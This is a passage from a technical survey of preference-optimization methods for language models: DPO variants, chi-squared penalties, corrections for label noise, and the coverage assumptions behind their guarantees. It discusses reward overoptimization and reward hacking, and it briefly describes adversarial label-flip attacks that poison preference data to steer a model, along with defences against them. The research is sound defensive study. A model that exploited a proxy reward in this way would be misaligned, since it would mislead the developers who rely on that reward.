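where z⁺ and z⁻ are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and w is the weight from the logistic function, as in DPO. This applies while the clip is inactive. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the two pushes are equal. If the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, the upward push becomes the larger of the two. In the three-response case, with a separate score for each response, this also lowers the score of c, which DPO leaves unchanged.

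Training commonly lowers the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses together. When both become much less likely, their ratios approach zero and the update approaches DPO's. The chi-squared term acts on responses that have become more likely, but here those responses are outside the dataset, so the loss never evaluates their ratios. The clip doesn't help either, because it acts only on pairs in the dataset. Only the assumption on V rules out a large gain for an unseen response. Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control V, for example by clipping, but that enforcing the limit on the policies themselves would mean checking every pair of responses, which may not be practical.

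The ratio is also awkward to compute with. It covers the whole response, so the code adds up the changes in log-probability over all tokens and then exponentiates the sum. For a 200-token response, the ratio is about 190 million if every token becomes 10% more likely, and below one in a billion if every token becomes 10% less likely. For the ratio to stay under 11, tokens can become only about 1.2% more likely on average.

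Huang and colleagues found that these ratios could make training unstable. Their code therefore replaces φ with

exp( clip[ α log z ] ) + γ log z,

where the clip keeps the exponent between −88 and 20. The lower limit prevents numerical underflow. The upper limit stops the first term from growing beyond about 485 million. It is a different clip from the one in the loss, which acts on the difference between two implicit rewards.

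The exponent α changes the method more than the clip does. With α = 1, the formula is the original link function. With α = ¼, the first term is the fourth root of the ratio, so a ratio of 190 million contributes only 117, and the corresponding penalty is between KL and chi-squared. According to Huang and colleagues, the same proof techniques give this version a single-policy guarantee, but with a slower rate in n.

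The weaker penalty also lets the policy move much further from the reference policy. With R = 1, β = 0.05 and γ = 1, the best policy can make a response about 18 times as likely as under the reference policy when α = 1, about 16,000 times when α = ¼, and about 485 million times under the KL penalty alone. Huang and colleagues describe a search over α = ¼ and α = 1, but their list of final settings gives values of 1.25 and 2. These are probably 1 + α, the order of the corresponding divergence. If so, only one of their six combinations of β and training length used the chi-squared penalty itself (β = 0.05 with two epochs), and the summarization experiments test a family of related penalties more than the one in Theorem 3.1.

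### With a separate reward model

The penalty can also be used in ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues call this version χ²-RLHF. Developers fit a reward model r̂ to the comparisons, then use a reinforcement learning method such as PPO to maximize

E_π[ r̂(x, y) − β · π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) + η · π(y|x) ) ].

This method needs no KL term because it never has to recover a reward from a policy. The small number η caps the ratio at 1/η. Without the cap, a few prompts with very large ratios could dominate the average penalty, and the guarantee would depend on the largest ratio of any candidate policy. The theorem holds for η up to β/(8R). At β = 0.1 and R = 1, the largest allowed η gives a cap of 80 and a maximum penalty of 8, far more than any policy could gain in reward.

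The guarantee for χ²-RLHF has the same three terms as χPO's, with R in place of V. It doesn't need the troublesome assumption about pairs of responses, because a reward model's scores are easy to keep within a range. Instead, it has two additional terms. One covers the error from using a finite set of prompts, which are easy to add because they need no human labels. The other covers any failure of the optimizer to find the best policy. However, developers again need a reward model and have to generate responses during training, both of which DPO was meant to avoid.

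*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides related evidence from outside language modelling. It studies agents trained on a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. It applies the chi-squared penalty to how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, and proves that optimizing the penalized proxy improves the true reward. In its benchmark environments, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty and often led to higher true reward.

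The strength of the penalty in that work depends on the quality of the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the weight as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. The weight is zero for a perfect proxy and 0.8σ for one with a correlation of 0.6. χPO has no comparable rule, because its β depends on quantities the developer usually can't measure.

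### The same penalty at sampling time

Huang, Block and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty without training the model. They start from best-of-N sampling, in which the reference model generates N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling also overoptimizes. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain a rare one that the reward model badly overrates.

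In the four-response example with the wrong fit, best-of-3 earns an average true reward of 0.39, but best-of-50 earns 0.04 because the bad response is nearly always in the sample. N must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to avoid bad ones that the reward model overrates, and in general no single value does both well. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for a comparison policy with a modest coverage coefficient, the loss of best-of-N can be of order ε^(2/3) even with the best N, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. The best possible loss is of order ε, which is smaller when ε is below 1.

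Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs by sampling from the pure chi-squared policy:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} over these responses equals 1.
3. Go through a sample of responses and accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β}, returning the first one accepted.

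No policy has to be turned back into a reward here, so it doesn't matter that some responses get zero probability. The loss has the same three terms as in χPO's theorem, with ε² as the error of the reward model:

√( C^π* · ε² ) + β · C^π* + ε²/β,

up to a constant. With β tuned, this matches the best possible rate. Once N is large enough, a further increase can't push performance below this guarantee. In the four-response example, the method earns 0.42 at β = 0.3 however large N becomes. The chi-squared penalty also saves computation. Sampling from its policy takes roughly R/β draws, whereas doing the same for the KL-regularized policy can take exp(R/β).

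The experiments used questions with checkable answers, so the true reward was whether the answer was right. On grade-school math problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and a weak reward model called OASST, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of the four reward models, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Across three tasks and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of twelve cases, though many of the differences were small enough to be noise. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang, Block and colleagues picked the best β for each case but held N at 8,192. Pessimism therefore seems to help mainly when the reward model is poor.

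Later work questions whether methods this complex are necessary. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges methods by how often their responses win a comparison instead of by average reward. On that measure, a simple variant of best-of-N provably avoids reward hacking and keeps the optimal statistical rate, though the paper says it may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) places best-of-N at the aggressive end of a range and chi-squared sampling at the pessimistic end, because chi-squared weights grow only linearly with the fitted reward. It also notes that any such method depends on the reference model producing good responses often enough to sample them.

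### Errors in the labels

The chi-squared penalty guards against gaps in the data, but χPO still treats every label as correct. Only the clip limits its log loss, so a mistaken label can have a large effect when it conflicts with a confident prediction. In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep χPO's link function but replace the log loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is at most 1. They prove that this version still has a single-policy guarantee and the 1/√n rate when labels flip at random.

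Zhou and colleagues' loss also corrects for flipped labels when the flip rate is known, as it is when a privacy mechanism flips them deliberately. For example, if the labels are +1 and −1 and a quarter of them flip, their average halves, so the loss multiplies each label by 2 to restore it.

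## Does label smoothing protect against overoptimization?

Label smoothing assumes that any recorded preference could be wrong. It stops DPO from becoming ever more certain about the pairs in the dataset, but it doesn't limit the probability of responses that nobody compared. By itself, it can't prevent the failures in the three-response and four-response examples.

Those failures come from missing coverage, which is a different problem from wrong labels. A label is wrong if a rater preferred a but the dataset records b, perhaps because of a slip or deliberate tampering. Coverage is missing if no rater ever saw c, and correcting every label would add no information about c.

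Honest disagreement between raters is a separate case because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for it. Estimates of noise often combine disagreement with error. For example, *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise at 20% to 40% of preference data, but it counts both ambiguous and incorrect preferences as noise.

### A finite target for each pair

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note called *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse it under the assumption that each label has flipped with probability ε, which is less than one half. The cDPO loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the label as recorded and the DPO loss for the opposite label:

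L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · L_DPO(y⁺, y⁻) + ε · L_DPO(y⁻, y⁺).

Let m be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is then −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m), and its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε). The derivative is zero when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ε, which happens at

m = log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

The implicit reward is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, so dividing the target margin by β converts it to a log-ratio. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target is about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm). Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one when the log-ratio is below this target, and does the reverse when it is above. DPO has no such target for a single comparison, because the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), which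 is negative at every finite margin.

A gap of 22 nats means that the chosen response has become about 3.5 billion times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. Long responses can easily reach even this large limit. If both responses have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 22 nats when each chosen token becomes 5.6% more likely and each rejected token 5.4% less likely.

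Label smoothing is easy to add to existing code. PyTorch's `DPOLoss` includes it as an option, which is set to zero (off) by default.

### What smoothing leaves undetermined

In the three-response example, the cDPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(a) to π(b). With the settings above, any policy for which π(a) is 3.5 billion times π(b) minimizes the loss, even if it outputs c 99% of the time. Raising ε to 0.4 lowers the required ratio to about 58 but still doesn't constrain π(c).

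Smoothing doesn't help in the four-response example either. If neither rare response appears in the data, the policies for the two competing reward functions have the same margin on every compared pair. Their cDPO losses are then equal for any ε, so training may select the wrong policy.

A label-smoothed loss depends on the policy only through its margins on the compared pairs. Any such loss can limit how confident the model becomes about those pairs, but it contains no pessimism about other responses.

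Smoothing might still reduce overoptimization indirectly. Its finite target limits how far training pushes each pair, much like early stopping, and this limits side effects on responses outside the dataset. But where DPO uses a weight w to raise the preferred response's probability and lower the rejected one's, cDPO uses w − ε for both. Until a pair reaches its target, its cDPO gradient has the same direction as its DPO gradient but is smaller. If that direction is harmful, smoothing can only reduce the damage, whereas RPO's supervised term changes the direction.

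### Correcting for a known flip rate

Smoothing also doesn't recover the preferences that raters would have expressed without errors. If response a truly wins with probability p and labels flip at rate ε, it wins in the dataset with probability

p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is closer to one half. With many comparisons, DPO fits p̃. cDPO smooths the already noisy labels, so it fits ε + (1 − 2ε)p̃, which is closer still to one half. In effect, it applies the noise a second time instead of removing it.

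Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed robust DPO (rDPO) to remove the effect of the flips. Its loss subtracts the reversed-label term and rescales:

L_rDPO = [ (1 − ε) · L_DPO(y⁺, y⁻) − ε · L_DPO(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the label noise, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss under the correct label. Let L be the DPO loss under the correct label and L′ the loss under the opposite label. With probability 1 − ε the observed label is correct, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L − εL′]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it has flipped, and the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)L′ − εL]/(1 − 2ε). In the weighted average of the two, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

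The table shows the fitted ratio π(a)/π(b) in the three-response example after a million comparisons between a and b, with β = 0.1 and with ε set to 0.1 in both modified losses.

| Loss | All labels correct | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 148 | 53 |
| cDPO | 53 | 24 |
| rDPO | 559 | 148 |

The correct ratio is 148. rDPO recovers it if the assumed flip rate is right but overestimates it if the labels were clean. cDPO underestimates the ratio in both columns. For responses with similar rewards, cDPO behaves roughly like DPO with β divided by 1 − 2ε, so here β would rise from 0.1 to 0.125. The four-response example showed that a larger β is not an adequate substitute for pessimism. All three losses leave π(c) undetermined.

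With few comparisons, rDPO can be less stable than DPO. Its weight on each pair is w + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never falls to zero. For a single comparison, the loss decreases without limit as the margin grows, whereas the DPO loss can't fall below zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues rule out this unlimited decrease in their analysis by assuming that the policy's scores are bounded.

### The guarantee for rDPO

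The main guarantee covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, apart from normalization. It assumes that the reference model wrote the responses and that labels flip independently at a known rate. If the compared responses differ in every feature direction, the learned policy's true reward falls short of that of the best KL-regularized policy by at most a constant times

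√κ / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n).

Here γ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function. The coverage number κ compares how much the features vary under a policy with how much they vary under the reference model in its least covered direction, taking the largest value over all candidate policies. The guarantee is therefore an all-policy one, and rDPO needs good coverage before its correction for flipped labels is useful. A dataset with no comparison involving c doesn't meet the condition on feature directions.

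Because of the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy with flipped labels as with clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are flipped, 25 times for 40% and 100 times for 45%.

If the compared responses don't differ in every feature direction, the bound has another term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues criticize rDPO for this slow rate and for relying on all-policy coverage. For neural networks, the bound on the estimated parameters also contains a term that never shrinks to zero.

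### Tests with flipped labels

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on writing positive completions for IMDb movie reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 comparisons after flipping 40% of the labels. The table shows the average reward at three points in training.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
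| DPO, flipped labels | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO, flipped labels | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO on clean labels showed no decline, so missing coverage did little harm on this task and the losses in the second row came from the flipped labels. The experiment therefore supports rDPO as a correction for wrong labels but doesn't test whether it prevents overoptimization in which unseen responses gain probability. The researchers also flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the flip rate.

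Smoothing gave better results with a separate reward model. When the researchers trained reward models on the flipped labels and then optimized policies with PPO, the average reward was 0.78 with the usual loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. cDPO's failure in the table may therefore depend on how the smoothed loss interacts with DPO's implicit reward.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also ran an experiment on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data without adding any flips. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. The order was the same with GPT-2-large. The comparison somewhat favoured rDPO, because the researchers chose the best of four values of ε for it and used the same value for cDPO.

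Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) made an independent comparison in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They used prompts from the same dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and a "gold" reward model that supplied both the labels and the final scores. Their own method, DP3O, learns soft labels from a separate preference model. The table gives the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

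| Method | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| cDPO | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| rDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Reward model distillation | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |

rDPO beat DPO only at the 30% flip rate. Without added flips, correcting for errors that weren't there may have made it overconfident, as in the million-comparison example. At 45%, it would need about 100 times as much data, and no method did well. cDPO did no better than DPO at any noise level, as in the DPO experiments of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

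### Penalizing confidence where raters disagree

cDPO and rDPO use one flip rate for the whole dataset. A developer with several votes on each pair, or a judge model that reports probabilities, can do better by treating some labels as more doubtful than others.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO-PRO for such soft labels. Let q be the estimated probability that raters prefer response y₁ to y₂. DPO-PRO considers every probability p that satisfies

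(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the size of the allowed error. It then trains on whichever p gives the highest loss. The loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at an end of the range. If the model favours y₁, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1 − q)), or zero if that is negative.

Kim and colleagues prove that this is the same as adding a penalty to the DPO loss. Away from the limits at 0 and 1, the penalty is √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|, where m is the margin between the two responses. It penalizes confidence most when raters are evenly split. With ρ = 0.1, a soft label of 0.9 gives a target probability of about 0.81. For any soft label between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, meaning a tie between the two responses.

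If q is 0 or 1, the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO, so with a single vote it changes nothing in the three-response example. Smoothing the label to 0.9 first would make the penalty active. With ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the target gap between a and b would then be about 14 nats, instead of the 22 from smoothing alone. The probability of c would still be unconstrained. DPO-PRO optimizes for the worst case only over the labels of pairs in the dataset.

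Kim and colleagues assume that the prompts and responses are reliable and argue that uncertainty about them should shrink as developers collect more data. They see uncertain preferences as the main reason to make DPO robust. This reasoning suits repeated rounds of data collection better than a fixed dataset, where more votes on the same pairs would not add the missing responses.

DPO-PRO had mixed results against DPO in tests that trained a Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, with a reward model supplying the true preferences. Without added noise, the best DPO-PRO setting had a win rate of 32.6% according to the reward model, compared with 29.8% for DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO did slightly better, at 28.2% compared with 27.8%. With 60% flipped, DPO-PRO did better, at 24.1% compared with 21.8%. But when 60% of labels are flipped, the data favour the wrong response on average, so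 a cautious method can win just by learning less from them.

### Estimating which labels flipped

Errors in real datasets are unlikely to be spread evenly. Raters may make more mistakes on long responses, for example. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability ε and minimize

−log[ (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ].

This is the exact negative log-likelihood of the recorded label, and the cDPO loss is an upper bound on it. Xu and colleagues prove that the exact loss has the same minimizer as with clean labels if the flip probabilities are correct. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had objected that the exact loss is biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss, but in that case the difference does not change the minimizer.

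The exact loss weights surprising labels very differently than cDPO and rDPO do. The next table gives the weight of a training pair at ε = 0.1 for different probabilities that the model assigns to the recorded preference.

| Model's probability for the recorded preference | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
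| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Flipping-aware DPO gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model, while the other three losses give such labels their largest weights. If the estimated flip probability exceeds one half, flipping-aware DPO trains the model towards the opposite preference.

The flip probabilities are difficult to estimate. Xu and colleagues predict them from response length, the likelihood the model assigns to the text, and the implicit rewards, and they alternate between updating this predictor and updating the language model. Their consistency theorem assumes that the flip probabilities are correct, while their convergence theorem for the predictor assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences. Neither theorem guarantees that the two will correct each other if both start out wrong, so a mistaken implicit reward could cause accurate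 labels to be treated as errors.

Flipping-aware DPO addresses only wrong labels. The "feature coverage" assumption in its theory concerns the features that predict flips, not the responses that a policy might produce. When ε is below one half, a single comparison also has no finite target margin, so the margin can grow without limit, as it does in DPO.

Other methods look for different kinds of bad label. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates flipped pairs from pairs that carry no useful preference. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip to steer the model towards a particular policy. This breaks rDPO's assumption that flips are random. In a log-linear model, each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights, so Yang and colleagues can bound the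 damage from up to K flips. Their defence removes or downweights the K pairs with the most influence. This can limit an attack, but removing pairs can't improve coverage and may reduce it.

### Soft labels from a separate preference model

DP3O obtains soft labels from ordinary datasets with one vote per pair. It first fits an explicit preference model, meaning a language model with an added output that scores responses, and uses the model to estimate the probability p̂ that raters prefer the chosen response. It then trains the policy towards a target probability of

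α + (1 − α)p̂,

where α sets how much the original label counts. Setting α to 1 gives DPO. cDPO would correspond to using the same target for every pair.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an explicit model learns preferences more reliably than DPO's implicit reward. In their experiments, the explicit model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones, even though both models started from the same language model and used the same data. When labels were assigned at random, the implicit model could memorize them but the explicit model could not. This suggests that the explicit model averages over similar pairs instead of fitting each label separately.

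Their theorem shows that accurate soft labels reduce the random variation in the loss, but errors in the preference model add a bias proportional to 1 − α. The bound concerns how well the policy predicts preferences on pairs like those in the dataset, not the true reward of the responses that the trained policy produces, so it addresses label noise but not missing coverage. An explicit preference model can score any response, including c in the three-response example, but DP3O uses it only on pairs in the dataset. Even if DP3O used the model to score c, the score might be wrong.

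An experiment with iterative DPO shows how errors in an explicit preference model can build up. In each round, the policy generates new responses, the preference model labels them, and the policy trains on the results. With clean labels, three rounds gave an average win rate of 72.7%, higher than DP3O's 68.0%. With 45% of the original labels flipped, the win rate was 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three. The training set covered more responses, but the preference model was too inaccurate to rank the new ones.

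### Combining label correction with a coverage penalty

Zhou and colleagues' Square-χPO addresses both wrong labels and missing coverage by combining χPO's link function with a squared loss. In the four-response example, a wrong fit therefore leads to the same policy as under χPO. DPO-COV also aims to address both problems.

The main theorem allows for two sources of wrong labels. A privacy mechanism flips labels at a known rate ε, so that nobody can be sure how any one rater voted. Separately, an unknown process replaces a fraction α of the labels with draws from arbitrary distributions. If the replacement happens first, then with a suitable β the loss relative to a policy π* is at most a constant times

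e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C^π* · [ √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) / (1 − 2ε) + √α ].

Label flips at a known rate ε worsen the bound by the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) as for rDPO, but this bound depends on the coverage of π* alone. The bound holds for general policy classes under χPO's assumptions, including the troublesome limit V.

More data can't remove the √α term. If R, V and C^π* all equal 1 and we ignore the unspecified constant, this term alone exceeds the full range of rewards once α is above about 1.8%. Zhou and colleagues believe that a finer analysis could replace √α with α. If the unknown corruption happens after the privacy mechanism, √α becomes √(α/(1 − 2ε)), because correcting for the known flips also magnifies the later errors.

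The Square-χPO experiments used 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial decisions, in which the lower-risk option was always preferred. The privacy mechanism flipped about 38% of the labels, and the corruption process had a rate of 10%. When corruption was applied before privacy, GPT-2-large trained with Square-χPO beat its starting model 67.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for χPO. When privacy was applied first, the figures were 60.0% and 59.8%. Both methods use the chi-squared link, so the comparison isolates the effect of the squared loss on noisy labels and does not test the benefit of the coverage penalty.

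## Are the assumptions behind the guarantees realistic?

The guarantees for RPO, VPO, χPO and rDPO depend on assumptions about the data, the raters, the model and the training run. No real language model meets all of them, but some of the assumptions are far less realistic than others.

| Assumption about | RPO | Offline VPO | χPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry plus random flips |
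| Source of the responses | Any | Any fixed policy | Reference model | Reference model |
| Coverage | Comparison policy, in reward differences | Best policy and trained policy, in features | Comparison policy, in probability ratios | All policies, in features |
| What the model can represent | True reward; convex class for the practical loss | Rewards linear in known features | Best policy under the mixed penalty | Log-linear policies |
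| Limits | Rewards | Reward weights | Rewards and implicit rewards | Policy scores |
| Training | Exact minimum | Exact minimum | Exact minimum | Exact minimum |

### Coverage compounds over tokens

χPO's theorem measures coverage on complete responses. The probability ratio of a response is the product of the ratios of its tokens, so for a response of T tokens

C^π = E_π[ z₁ · z₂ · … · z_T ],

where z_t is the probability of token t under π divided by its probability under the reference model, given the earlier tokens. Suppose z_t averages c under π, whatever the earlier tokens were. Averaging over the last token replaces z_T with c, averaging over the token before it gives another factor of c, and so on back to the start. The result is C^π = c^T.

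With c = 1.05 and 200 tokens, C^π is about 17,000, even though the policy differs only slightly from the reference model at each token. For example, if the reference model chooses evenly between two options at each token, a policy that chooses between them 61% to 39% has c = 1.05. KL divergence adds up over tokens instead of multiplying, as a lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states, so the same policy has a KL divergence of only about 5.

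If we ignore the other factors in the theorem, the statistical error is √(C^π/n). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 200 comparisons when C^π is 2 and 1.7 million when C^π is 17,000.

Trained models can drift much further than this. The average of a ratio is at least the exponential of its average logarithm, so the coverage coefficient C^π is at least exp(KL). In Song and colleagues' summarization experiment, the KL divergence was 69 for DPO and 49 for HyPO, so the coefficients were at least 9 × 10²⁹ and 1.9 × 10²¹, respectively.

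In practice, the change is not equal at every token. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that a DPO-trained model differed from its reference model most in the early tokens and much less later. If only the first 20 tokens changed, a per-token value of 1.05 would give a coefficient of just 2.7. But larger changes at those tokens would cancel the benefit, since a value of 1.5 over 20 tokens gives a coefficient of about 3,300.

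The dependence on coverage is unavoidable in the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method that works from an imperfect reward model, there are problems on which it loses at least ¼ · √(C^π* · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. With a coverage coefficient C^π* of 17,000 and a typical error ε of 0.01, the loss is at least 0.33. They add that mean squared error may not be the tightest way to measure a reward model's errors, so such bounds may be conservative.

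### Which policies the data can cover

Coverage can be good even when responses are long. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the comparison policy is the same model restricted to its correct answers. Each of those answers becomes 1/p times as likely, so the coverage coefficient is 1/p, however long the answers are. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, for example, the coefficient is 10.

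For tasks with checkable answers, developers can estimate p by sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues point to studies of repeated sampling as evidence that language models often cover good responses well on standard tasks. The coefficient averages 1/p over prompts, so a few very hard prompts can make it very large. But it can be kept low by choosing a comparison policy that matches the reference model on those prompts, which gives up any improvement there.

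Having a perfect judge pick the best of 16 samples from the reference model also gives a well-covered policy, because no response becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The coverage coefficient is about 8 if there are no ties. If χPO's other assumptions held and the dataset were large enough, it would do nearly as well as this policy.

The size of that improvement depends on which quality is being rewarded. In the 200-token example, suppose the reward is the share of tokens that come from the better option. The reference model averages 0.50 and the 61–39 policy averages 0.61. Best-of-16 reaches 0.56, more than half of the gain, with a coefficient of about 8 instead of 17,000. With 2,000 tokens, best-of-16 reaches only 0.52 because the share varies less between samples. Good coverage is therefore plausible for qualities that vary between whole responses,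 such as whether an answer is right, but less plausible for style that requires a small change at every token of a long response.

### Measuring coverage in language models

The ratio for one response is easy to compute. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which sums the differences in log-probability between two models over all tokens. Its code then limits the sum to between −50 and 50 before exponentiating, for numerical stability. The ratio can still reach 5 × 10²¹.

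Averaging the ratios is harder. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) used DPO to train a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, then drew 4,000 samples per prompt to estimate its KL divergence from the starting model. Some estimates still varied widely because of rare samples, often negative reviews that were likely under the starting model. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm, so rare responses with huge ratios can affect it even more. Sampling from a trained model also measures only that model's coverage, but the theorem needs the coverage of a good comparison policy, and nobody has such a policy to sample from.

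In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a less fragile measure, the coverage profile. It is the probability that a response drawn from a target policy is at least N times as likely under that policy as under the model. They trained models on a graph reasoning task with responses of different lengths. At the end of training, KL divergence was proportional to response length, but the coverage profile did not depend on length. The profile also predicted best-of-N performance better than KL divergence did when N was large.

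These models were trained to predict data, not on preferences, but their coverage profile suggests that χPO's guarantee may be more useful than the average ratio implies. In the 200-token example, a typical ratio is about 155, but rare responses with extreme ratios raise the average to 17,000. The theorem holds for every comparison policy, including one that drops the 5% of responses with the highest ratios. That policy has a coefficient of about 1,500 and loses at most about 5% of the reward range. Chen and colleagues caution that neither KL divergence nor the coverage profile can generally be estimated when the target's probabilities are unknown.

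### Is coverage of features a milder requirement?

RPO and VPO can avoid the compounding because their coverage conditions depend on which errors are possible in the reward function. In the 200-token example, suppose the reward is known to depend only on the share of tokens from the better option, and the reference model supplies both the data and RPO's baseline. The reward then has one unknown weight. An error of one unit in that weight typically changes the reward difference between two responses in the data by 0.05, and it changes the average reward difference between the 61–39 policy and the baseline by 0.11. RPO's coverage coefficient is the ratio of the second change to the first, about 2.2, and it grows with the square root of the response length, not exponentially.

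This advantage comes from knowing the relevant feature. If the reward could be wrong about each response separately, RPO's coefficient would be √((C^π − 1)/2), or about 93. The bound contains its square, about 8,600, so it would be no better than one based on C^π. A neural network's reward class lies at an unknown point between these extremes. Huang and colleagues say their proof techniques can't use such structure, so χPO's bound contains C^π even when the reward is simple.

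Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, also measure coverage by features. This measure can be far lower than the largest probability ratio, but they construct problems in which it still grows exponentially with the distance between two policies' parameters. On those problems, any method that uses only comparisons from the starting model needs an amount of data proportional to C/ε² to estimate the parameters to within ε. DPO that collects new comparisons from the current policy each round needs far less, about C · log(1/ε), because each round's policy covers the target better than the last.

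Coverage can also be measured one step at a time. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that step-level coverage is never worse than coverage of whole trajectories, can be exponentially better, and is enough for learning from overall outcomes. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) extends this approach to preferences between trajectories. If each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the loss of its pessimistic method is about H² · √(C/n), where C is the step-level coverage coefficient.

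Step-level coverage helps less than it seems to for ordinary text generation. It compares how often two policies reach the same state and take the same action there. When a model writes text, the state is everything written so far, so at the last token step-level coverage compares the probabilities of complete responses. Step-level coverage is better when different histories lead to the same state, as when several move orders in a game produce the same position. Even then it may not be enough. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory earns a reward only when every step succeeds, as in a proof, any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories despite good step-level coverage.

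### Responses from other models

χPO's theorem assumes that the reference model wrote both responses in every pair. This lets a single probability ratio do two jobs, measuring how far the policy has moved and how little the data reveal about its responses. With UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, these are different quantities. A response might be common under the reference model but missing from the dataset, and the penalty for moving towards it would be small even though no rater had judged anything like it. The three-response example works this way, because the reference model gives c 10% of the time but the comparisons leave it out.

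The theorem still holds under a small mismatch between the reference model and the policy that wrote the data, but it requires more comparisons. If no response is more than K times as likely under the reference model as under that policy, the squared error on pairs from the reference model is at most K² times the squared error on pairs from the data, so the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of K². But K compounds over tokens. If the largest ratio is 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, K is about 17,000 and K² is about 300 million.

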